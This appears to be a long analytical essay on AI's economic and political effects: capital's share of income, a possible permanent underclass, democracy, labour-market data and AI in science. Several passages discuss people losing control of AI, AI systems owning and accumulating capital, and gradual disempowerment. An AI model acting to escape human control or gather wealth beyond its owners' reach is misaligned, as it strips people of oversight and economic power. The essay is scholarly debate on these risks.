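Running AI systems takes chips and electricity, and a country whose labour had lost its value would have to pay for both out of the little capital it owned.

### Would capital take everything?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way, but not that it must approach 100 percent. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that it would do so only if machines were perfect substitutes for people, which means an infinite elasticity of substitution and not just one above 1, or if capital kept growing relative to labour without limit.

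Growth can continue without limit only if the return on capital stays high enough. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year for waiting, and a machine also has to earn back the value it loses. The latest AI hardware might lose 30 percent a year, mostly because something better comes out, so a new machine has to earn about 33 percent a year to be worth building. The progress that makes machines better substitutes for workers also makes them obsolete sooner. If the return dropped below the required level, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps when its share of income had reached 70 or 80 percent.

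A return of 33 percent is enormous by today's standards, but it might not be for machines that build machines. A robot factory that could copy itself in a year would earn about 100 percent. The return probably couldn't stay that high forever, because something like land would eventually run short. But the extra income would then go to landowners, which wouldn't help people who owned neither land nor machines.

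Mowshowitz objects that Albrecht asks how easily capital can replace labour in a world where, by assumption, it already has. The objection is fair for a world with AGI, but Albrecht is mostly interested in the decades before it, when people still do some of the work. Albrecht also uses capital's share of income as a stand-in for inequality, and his model has only one kind of saver, so it can't show whether patient families would build wealth faster than the rest.

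If capital's share of income stopped at 70 percent, a few people could still own most of the capital and be vastly richer than everyone else. But workers would still receive the other 30 percent, and people who earn wages can save. Albrecht's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that people without capital would be shut out than against the claim that they would be left far behind.

### Would people still own the capital?

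Mowshowitz says Trammell and Patel's conclusion is "basic math" given their premises. But he objects to premises they never state, including that people survive, stay in control, invest sensibly and keep owning most of the capital, and that property rights last.

Who would end up at the bottom depends partly on whether AI systems can own property. By Trammell and Patel's reasoning, wealth goes to whoever saves the most and invests the best. An AI system that could own property, and was instructed to make it grow, would save more and invest better than any human family. One commenter under their essay expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because fast technological change creates new kinds of capital and AI systems would be the first to know which ones were valuable. Today's shareholders would then eventually end up at the bottom with everyone else. This wouldn't happen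 if AI systems only managed money for human owners who could still dismiss them, so the outcome depends on what the law allows and whether people can enforce it.

### Richer, with no way up

The second family in the table of invented fortunes never overtakes the third, yet after 50 years it spends $117,000 a year. Its main difficulty is at the start, when it has $1,000 a year to live on. High returns widen the gap between large and small fortunes, but they also let people escape poverty with small savings. Someone who still earned a wage and saved $1,000 a year at a 20 percent return would have about $1.2 million after 30 years. Trammell made the same point in the debate, saying that even without redistribution "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people".

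The claim that people who start with far less capital can't catch up follows from fairly mild assumptions about saving and returns. The stronger claim that they can't acquire capital at all also requires that they have no wage to save from and that nobody gives them anything. If Restrepo is right that average wages would hold up, most people could still build a comfortable fortune, although they would keep falling behind the owners of compute. If wages fell below the cost of living, the quarter of Americans who own nothing would have no money to invest.

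As Mowshowitz says, cheap goods and free markets would not be enough for people without capital. They would need public support or private charity. This would not have to take a large share of economic output. If output per person rose a hundredfold, 1 percent of it, shared equally, would give everyone today's average income. Trammell and Patel would go much further, with a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital, because they want to limit inequality itself.

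Mowshowitz and Patel disagree about whether the wealth gap would matter once everyone was comfortable. Patel finds it hard to justify a world in which Larry Page's heirs own galaxies, even if everybody else has $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and let others have the galaxies. He does fear extreme inequality, but because rich people can turn wealth into power and could use it to take away what everyone else has.

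## Would people who are not needed keep political power?

People whose work nobody needed could keep political power, but probably not by the means that first won it for them. The claim that a permanent underclass would lose political power starts from the theory that elites let other people vote because they needed or feared them. If machines removed both reasons, people would need some other way to keep the vote.

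### Why rulers shared power

Nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites feared revolution and that a promise to share their money wouldn't have prevented one. In their model, workers can threaten revolt only in some years, such as during a slump or after a lost war. Workers don't trust the promise because they know the rich will pay in those years but stop once the danger passes.

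Suppose a worker earns £100 a year, a revolution would permanently raise that to £130, and redistributing the highest tax the rich couldn't dodge would raise it to £140. (The amounts are invented, and each year's money counts for 5 percent less than the previous year's.) If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, a promise to redistribute in those years is worth about £106 a year, less than the £130 from revolution, so workers revolt. Giving them the vote would prevent this, because poor voters can set the tax every year and get £140. But if revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth about £136, and the rich can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state long before it got a working democracy.

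The history broadly fits. Riots in London's Hyde Park came a year before the Reform Act of 1867, which enlarged the British electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands also introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

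von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracy spread, doubts that fear of revolt was the main motive, partly because countries with heavily armed populations aren't noticeably more democratic. The review gives more weight to what rulers needed from people. Mass armies were easier to raise if soldiers could vote, and most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers wanted a say in return. Factory owners needed educated workers, which made public schooling less objectionable to them.

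These accounts disagree about the past but raise the same worry about AGI. People had leverage because they could strike, fight and pay taxes, and they could lose it if machines do the work, fight the wars and produce the income that governments tax.

### Could rulers take the vote back?

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) thinks a major decline of democracy is more likely than not. He bases this mainly on how rare democracy has been over the past five thousand years, and puts less trust in economic theories of democracy. If those theories are right, he thinks automation would make elites more likely to resist democracy. They would risk less by refusing it, because strikes would be pointless and machines could put down protests, and they might lose more by accepting it, because voters without wages might demand far more redistribution.

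In *Escape the Permanent Underclass*, Michael Taylor (2026) makes the first point more bluntly: "You can't go on strike if ChatGPT can break the picket line."

The second point depends on how much voters would ask for. The political scientist Boix writes that democracy is possible only when voters accept that they may lose elections and get policies they don't want. Owners could easily accept a tax of 1 percent, which would be enough to support everyone if output had grown a hundredfold. A majority that wanted to divide up the owners' fortunes would give the owners a much stronger reason to stop holding elections.

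Democracy could also weaken without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a state in which elections and oversight boards survive, but AI systems carry out policy in ways that few citizens can follow. Protests achieve less because the state can predict them and doesn't need the protesters' cooperation. As ordinary people contribute less in tax, the state also loses less by reducing their power.

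Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't show whether people would lose the vote, because it assumes that nobody can take it back. In the model, a country that was already democratic when machines took over would stay democratic. They defend the assumption by arguing that it is hard to exclude people once political parties exist. But France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after a revolution had brought in universal male suffrage, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed in 1851. One reason it is hard to exclude people today is that they could stop working or fill the streets, and automation would make those threats less effective. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect that dictatorships with AGI wouldn't democratise, and a weaker one to expect that democracies would fall.

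### States that live off oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. They look for evidence in rentier states, which get much of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens' work. A government funded by oil doesn't need a skilled population to tax, so it has little financial reason to build good schools. They expect AGI to have a similar but stronger effect, because oil runs out and still takes some people to extract.

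Drago and Laine also suggest a warning sign, which is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies. They would conclude that the curse had begun if that share reached levels like oil's, which is about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In the average rich country, taxes on all companies brought in 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022.

Oil states don't all treat their people alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. *Position* (2026), a paper that uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI early, lists Oman among countries where most people live in abject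 poverty, which seems inconsistent with these figures.

Drago and Laine accept the political scientists Eibl and Hertog's explanation that Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared revolt. They don't think such fear would protect people after AGI, since a state with constant surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear revolt. Even at best, Oman's people have comfort without political power. The sultan can withdraw their benefits, and they can't vote him out. Von Knebel thinks autocracies that provide for their people in this way might be the most stable of all, because they would have popular support.

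Norway is a more encouraging example. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the opposite example, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions caused Norway's better outcome.

*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) makes a more careful comparison. It matches each of twelve countries where oil discoveries had peaked with a weighted mixture of countries that had similar histories but no such peak. After the peak, the oil countries scored on average 8 percent lower on democracy than their matches. Only India and Colombia had been highly democratic beforehand, and neither changed significantly.

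In this study, Viet Nam's democracy score, on a scale from −10 to 10, stayed at −7 for thirty years while its match's score rose to about 6. The difference arose because Viet Nam did not democratise. Drago and Laine cite the study as showing that most states became less democratic after finding oil, which isn't quite what it found. The study also dates the change from the peak of discoveries, not from the first one, and two countries are weak evidence that democracies are safe.

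In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei find that windfalls from natural resources have no effect on democracies and mixed effects on autocracies. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent find no robust long-run effect of oil income on democracy. If AGI affected politics the way oil does, established democracies would have a fairly good chance of remaining democratic.

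But oil replaces only one of the three sources of leverage. Norway still gets most of its revenue from elsewhere, and it needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. The oil evidence shows that a government can have plenty of its own money and stay democratic, but no country has yet tried to stay democratic when it didn't need its people for anything else either.

### The power to disrupt

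Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour stops being scarce, and they consider efforts to keep it scarce hopeless. They argue that power can come from "being necessary for production" or from "being sufficient for destruction", and that many people could have the second kind without the first. One fear about AI is that it will help more and more people make things like biological weapons. A worker who threatened to release a virus unless the rich paid would be committing a crime today, but they point out that this is a matter of law, not technology. With some imagination, they think, a society could give people enough power to demand a say but not enough to destroy the world.

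They don't describe such a system, and it would be difficult to design. A strike works only if many people join it, so it gives power to large groups with a common complaint, whereas a virus gives power to anyone willing to use it. Von Knebel considers a milder version, in which cheap autonomous drones spread beyond governments and make rulers cautious again, but warns that dangerous people would get them too. A government would also have a strong reason to use its surveillance to prevent all this, and most citizens would probably support it.

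They also argue that, even without threats from anyone, societies could maintain democracy on purpose once the economy no longer sustained it, just as people had to start going to the gym when physical work no longer kept them fit. While democracy lasts, redistribution should get easier, because the state would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to make them work hard, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

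The gym comparison is good but not entirely comforting. Trammell and Patel themselves note that obesity rose as physical work declined. And someone who skips the gym mostly harms themselves, whereas the people best placed to let democracy decline might gain from it. Voters would have to create the protections while they still had the power to insist on them. This is one reason Trammell and Patel want to spread the ownership of capital as well as the income from it.

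### Would owners be any safer?

So far the owners of the machines have held power. Fernando Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that they would be disposable too. A share in an AI company is a claim on its profits, which has value only if the state enforces it. Once machines do the work, run the companies and fight the wars, the state would need neither shareholders nor workers.

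Borretti imagines a war in which the government wants to requisition factories and the owners go to court. The government arrests them and takes their shares. The ownership records change, and the same AI systems go on building the same missiles for a board of generals and politicians. States that respect property have done better than states that confiscate it, but Borretti's explanation is that people won't work hard or invest if they expect to be robbed. Obedient machines would work just as hard after the government seized them.

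Much of this is persuasive, but it depends on Borretti's belief that the rich have little political power of their own, which he admits he can't establish in one essay. He also doesn't explain why the state in his scenario pays welfare to millions of unemployed people it has no use for. So even in his scenario, people who are useless to the state don't always lose everything.

The same weakness of property rights that exposes owners to a strong state could help people without capital. If a government can take over the machines without harming production, a government that still answers to voters can share out what the machines produce. Whether people without capital benefit therefore depends on who controls the state.

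In the last stage Borretti describes, nobody keeps political power. People in government are slower than AI and need sleep, so in a conflict the advantage goes to states that leave more decisions to machines. Eventually leaders choose from a list of options that AI systems have written for them. Borretti thinks this would happen even with perfect alignment, where AI reliably serves people, because people would still depend on machines they couldn't resist. This conclusion may be too hasty, because rival governments could agree to keep people in charge of some decisions, though each would be tempted to cheat.

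The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts the usual picture for a related reason. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), he finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet remains under human control and subject to 2025 property law. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI altogether. If they kept control, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably as goods became abundant, and he asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone already had all the material goods they wanted. Ownership would still matter to anyone who wanted to be sure of keeping those goods. Property law could well change, but the changes could favour the people who write it.

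### Does the law only follow power?

The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objects that people who worry about this treat law, rights and institutions as if they only ratified the interests of owners. Some evidence supports him. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute most extensions of the vote to fear, but they think British women gained it in 1918 and 1928 mostly because attitudes had changed. Retired people also keep their votes and pensions, although few employers need their work.

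Neither case fully answers the question. Acemoglu and Robinson think values could win women the vote because letting them vote didn't threaten to redistribute much from rich to poor. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves. Institutions do constrain powerful people, but partly because officials, soldiers and voters have been willing to defend them and able to make trouble.

Whether they would still constrain anyone after AGI depends on whom the machines obey, and each view assumes a different answer.

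| View | Whom AI systems obey |
|---|---|
| Drago and Laine | The companies and states that control them |
| Trammell and Patel | Their owners, whom a democratic state can still tax |
| Borretti | Their owners, then the state, and in practice no human |
| Ben Thompson in Stratechery | Probably no one, or else people living under new ideas of property |

Krier's objection holds only if the people who command AI systems remain answerable to courts and legislatures. The reader who criticised the Norway comparison also found it implausible that AI would be able to do every job without being dangerous, while a handful of companies and states stayed safely in control.

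A president who wants to ignore an election today needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever held office, nobody would be left to refuse. If they obeyed only lawful orders, they could refuse unlawful ones as soldiers can now, even if no citizen's labour was worth anything. But a president who could change their instructions could remove that protection, so more than one person would have to control the instructions.

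## Does the job market show any of this yet?

The American job market shows one possible early sign of falling demand for human labour. Employers are hiring fewer young people for office jobs that AI can partly do. Most other people who want work still have it.

### Nearly everyone still has a job

*BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that 80.7 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job in November 2026. Imas said in Patel's June debate that the rate had been higher only around 2000. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, although forecasters on an Indeed Hiring Lab panel had expected it to rise to nearly 4.4 percent by December.

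U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that hourly wages had risen by 3 percent in a year while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Rainey adds that unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year.

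Berger thinks the million is mostly a statistical illusion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted new population estimates in January without revising the earlier months. In an experimental series that does revise them, the labour force grew by 337,000. That growth is still slow, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady, and Berger treats a monthly loss of 6,000 jobs as noise.

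Few people use AI heavily at work, which is one reason not to expect larger effects yet. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 16 percent of employees use AI daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer survey of 38,375 adults, which found that 55 percent of workers don't use it regularly. Only 9 percent said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Surveys of employees can miss some automation, though, because a company can replace its call centre with an AI system that none of its remaining employees need to use.

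### The missing office jobs

In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped set up, estimate that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

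The figure of 1.5 million depends on extending the growth trend of 2005 to 2019, which would give about 33.4 million white-collar jobs instead of the actual 31.9 million or so. If growth had slowed by only 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019, for any reason, the gap would be just as large. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Slow growth of the labour force may also have contributed, but it can't easily explain why office jobs declined while other jobs increased.

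According to the report, the share of job postings that were entry-level in industries that use AI widely was, in the year to June 2026, 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

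Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Nothing comparable happened to experienced workers. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent.

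The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs aren't leaving or losing them more often than before. Base pay there has barely changed relative to pay in less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The decline is concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself. Anthropic classifies requests to its model Claude as either automating a task or helping a person with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's automation score was associated with about 10 percent less employment growth for the youngest workers, and with almost no difference for those over 40. Where people mostly used Claude for help, employment was flat or rising. This pattern is the best reason to suspect AI, because higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce it.

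### How much of it is AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect, and they report several results that weaken the case for one. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but that gain had disappeared by late 2022. Relative employment then fell about another 17 points. A return to normal can explain only the first fall.

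Interest rates don't seem to explain the second fall either. The estimate is about 18 points after controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to them. The result also holds without technology firms or computer occupations, which matters because technology companies hired far too many people during the pandemic. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks new research on college majors provides stronger evidence of AI's role, but that the correction in technology hiring still plays a part.

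Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halves to 9 points, and with their other controls added, it could be zero. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, so the control may remove part of AI's own effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so there are few graduate jobs with little exposure to AI to use as a comparison.

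A larger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and some entry-level jobs may have moved to small new companies outside it. But Tucker's study of government administrative records found a pattern similar to ADP's. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, attribute much of the apparent AI effect to remote work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result with payroll records.

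Several studies, including work by Gimbel and colleagues and by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, find no effect on total employment in exposed jobs. These findings don't contradict the payroll results, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. Even a 19 percent gap among them would lower total employment in exposed jobs by less than 2 percent. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews recent studies and calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

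*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) finds almost the reverse of the payroll study. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They detected no effect on employment, but estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in jobs where people use AI most. The losses were largest among the lowest earners, and there was no significant effect on top earners. They estimate total losses of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

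Edlich and Slok call their estimate causal, but comparing exposed and unexposed jobs before and after 2023 would also pick up anything else that affected the exposed jobs at that time. Until somebody reconciles their result with the payroll records, it seems fair to say that AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, by an unknown amount, and that nobody has shown it has caused a general fall in wages.

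### What happened to the telephone operators

Work can disappear without mass unemployment. In the debate with Patel, Imas gives the example of American telephone operators, whose jobs machines took over between 1920 and 1940. The change took 20 years even though the technology already existed. Imas cites a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* which found that the operators moved into lower-paid work and that most were underemployed. The national unemployment rate would have been a poor measure of what happened to them, especially once the Great Depression had put millions of other people out of work.

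Imas connects this to what the policy researcher Molly Kinder calls the "messy middle", in which AI displaces people steadily for years but never fast enough to cause an emergency. Governments can spend heavily when they have to, as they did during the pandemic, and Imas thinks a rapid rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percentage points would make them act. They might never act if people move into worse jobs slowly.

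A rough calculation shows how much the speed of change matters. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, estimate for the consultancy McKinsey that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations within a decade. Suppose each of them takes six months to find a new job. If the moves were spread evenly over ten years, about 550,000 more people would be out of work at any one time, or 0.3 percent of a labour force of roughly 170 million. If all 11 million had to move in a single year, the share would be over 3 percent.

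Ramírez and colleagues expect the economy to create more jobs than it automates, and many of the new ones to pay well. But about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Only one in seven displaced workers could change jobs with little or no retraining, and the rest could easily end up like the operators.

The messy middle also makes compensation difficult. Patel pointed out that a government wouldn't know exactly who had lost a job to AI, and that voters on ordinary pay might not accept a $200,000 cheque for a former Meta engineer. It would be harder still to compensate people who were never hired, because they have no redundancy notice to prove their loss. That loss can be large, as it is for a graduate who would have got an office job in 2019 and now works in a shop.

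Trammell thinks the scenario is possible but unlikely to last, because technology that can automate so many jobs should also make the economy grow fast. The exception is AI that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and the AI costs $195,000, the engineer loses that income and the economy gains $5,000. If the AI costs $20,000, the economy gains $180,000, and the winners could compensate the engineer almost in full.

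Falling pay among people who keep working matters to the idea of a permanent underclass mainly because it reduces saving. Someone whose pay drops from $60,000 to $40,000 still counts as employed but may have nothing left to invest. A country's wage earners could lose much of their ability to build wealth this way while unemployment stayed at 4 percent.

### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts resemble the messy middle more than a collapse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts asked to assume rapid AI progress expected annual growth of around 4 percent. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs. The part due to AI would average about 0.15 percentage points a year, which would be hard to notice in any single year.

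When the institute broke down the disagreement among the experts it surveyed, most of it came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how quickly they thought AI would improve. This suggests that they would still disagree about jobs even if they agreed on when AGI would arrive.

In a separate poll in April and May 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, said 2047. The poll predates the AI developments of the second half of 2026.

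Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh found in a 2026 post, which Imas described in the debate, that economists' forecasts for the labour market vary widely. They recommend prediction markets, which combine many people's bets into one forecast. Imas agrees, since he thinks economists have a terrible record on this subject. Two centuries ago, David Ricardo foresaw that machines would take over many of the jobs around him, but he expected mass unemployment because he didn't foresee the new jobs. Prediction markets should work well for next year's unemployment rate but may help less with 2050, because few people want to tie up money in a bet for 24 years.

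### How to recognise full automation

We would expect both an ordinary new technology and the first stage of full automation to reduce hiring of young office workers, so a fall in hiring can't tell us which is happening. Rising wages couldn't either, because in Korinek and Suh's model pay can rise for years before it collapses. Labour's share of national income wouldn't help much early on, and economists disagree about whether it has fallen so far. Imas mentions research by Atkinson suggesting that the American share hasn't fallen at all if the accounting rules stay the same.

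Three other measurements would be more informative.

| Measurement | Ordinary disruption | Start of full automation | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs | Holds up or grows | Falls as it has for the young | Up about 10% since late 2022 for ages 35–49 |
| Work for people who lose their jobs | Other jobs exist, perhaps at lower pay | Other jobs disappear too | 80.7% of prime-age adults employed |
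| Capital's share along the whole supply chain | Stays well below 100% | Reaches 100% for some goods | About 50% for US electronics |

The third comes from Trammell, and it corrects a common mistake about automated factories. A factory with no workers still buys parts and machines that people elsewhere helped to make. To count those people, economists trace each dollar of sales back through the suppliers:

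k = c + s₁k₁ + s₂k₂ + …

Here k is the share of the price that goes to capital along the whole supply chain, and c is the part of each dollar that goes to the factory's own capital. The factory pays s₁ of each dollar to its first supplier, whose own whole-chain capital share is k₁, and so on. Suppose a phone factory pays 10 cents of each dollar in wages, keeps 30 for its owners and spends 60 on suppliers whose whole-chain capital share is one half. Then k is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.5, or 60 percent. If the factory replaces all its workers and the owners keep the savings, k rises only to 70 percent, because the other 30 cents still go to workers further down the chain.

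Trammell's figure of about half for American computers and electronics is a share of this kind, and he says it has been very stable. He expects some goods to eventually reach 100 percent, with no human work anywhere in the chain, which he considers a real break with the past. That wouldn't mean labour's share of the whole economy was about to vanish, since people might spend the money they saved on human services.

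The measure could also give a false alarm. If a chip company with few competitors doubles its prices, capital's share of the price of a computer goes up even though no machine has replaced anyone. It would therefore help to count the hours of human work along the chain as well as the money.

Compute prices are also worth watching. Trammell describes their long fall as a sign that people kept running out of valuable uses for computation, and economists have found that spending on it has declined as a share of the economy. But Patel noted in June that an H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. A temporary shortage could explain that. If spending on compute rose as a share of the economy for many years, the economy would look more like the one Restrepo describes, in which compute earns nearly all the income.

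Better data on jobs would also help. Imas complains that nobody properly tracks which jobs are appearing and disappearing. Another of Imas's complaints is that O*NET, the American database of what workers do in each occupation, is rarely updated and of poor quality. The payroll study's main measures of exposure to AI use O*NET's task lists. If those lists are out of date, researchers may be sorting jobs by what people used to do in them.

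## What would be left for academic researchers?

AI already does much of a researcher's day-to-day work, and AGI could by definition do the rest. People would then do research mainly because they wanted to understand something for themselves, or because somebody would pay for a human to do it. In late 2026, most fields are still some way from that point. AI can prove famous theorems, but people run most experiments, check the results and decide which ones matter.

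### What AI does at each step

In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), three OpenAI employees, Liao, Shan and Chatterji, analysed over half a million research messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. Academics exploring a field often asked it what to investigate. Once they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied the idea and asked for help refining or evaluating it.

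For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers judged how novel, testable and likely to be true hypotheses were, some from their own papers and some from AI. The AI systems rarely suggested that an effect might not exist. This bias is a weakness because much of science consists of finding out that a plausible idea is wrong.

How much AI helps with gathering data depends on where the data come from. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) finds that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models to predict or generate data. A specialised model may predict what a protein does, but somebody still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall (*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*) that the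 experiments machines can run are mostly in chemistry, and that anything involving animals is much harder.

AI has gone furthest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

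In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Because a machine can try thousands of problems at once, it can produce many results even with a success rate of about 9 percent, which would be poor for someone who spent a year on each problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error.

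Reading and writing account for more than half of the average academic's research messages in the OpenAI study. Academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. The other answers weren't necessarily right, since people may also give up on a bad answer or miss a mistake.

Deciding what matters seems to be the hardest step to automate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first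 attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work wouldn't have solved the problem.

This is one organisation's standard, and two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, the contrast with mathematics makes sense. Bernhard Riemann posed the question in 1859, mathematicians agreed that it was important, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A research group has none of these advantages when it decides what to study next.

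### More ideas than anyone can test

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

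Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and used to think of ten. If AI helps it think of thirty, it can still test only ten, and the backlog grows by twenty a month. The extra ideas lead to more discoveries only if the laboratory gets better at choosing among them. If better choices raise the share of tests that succeed from one in ten to two in ten, the laboratory makes two discoveries a month instead of one.

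Codreanu thinks AI could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Gamble (2026), he describes systems that would score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Somebody would still have to decide how to weigh a cheap test of a minor idea against an expensive test of an important one.

Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In mathematics or computer science, checking means going through a proof or some code, which machines can increasingly do, but in biology it often means running an experiment. Codreanu expects people to remain necessary for validation "at least in the short and medium term". Catalini and colleagues make the stronger claim that human checking is a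 permanent bottleneck.

Google employees led the survey. The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI, and the hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. The moving bottleneck is more convincing than the exact numbers, because it is what one would expect if AI speeds up thinking and typing more than it speeds up cell cultures.

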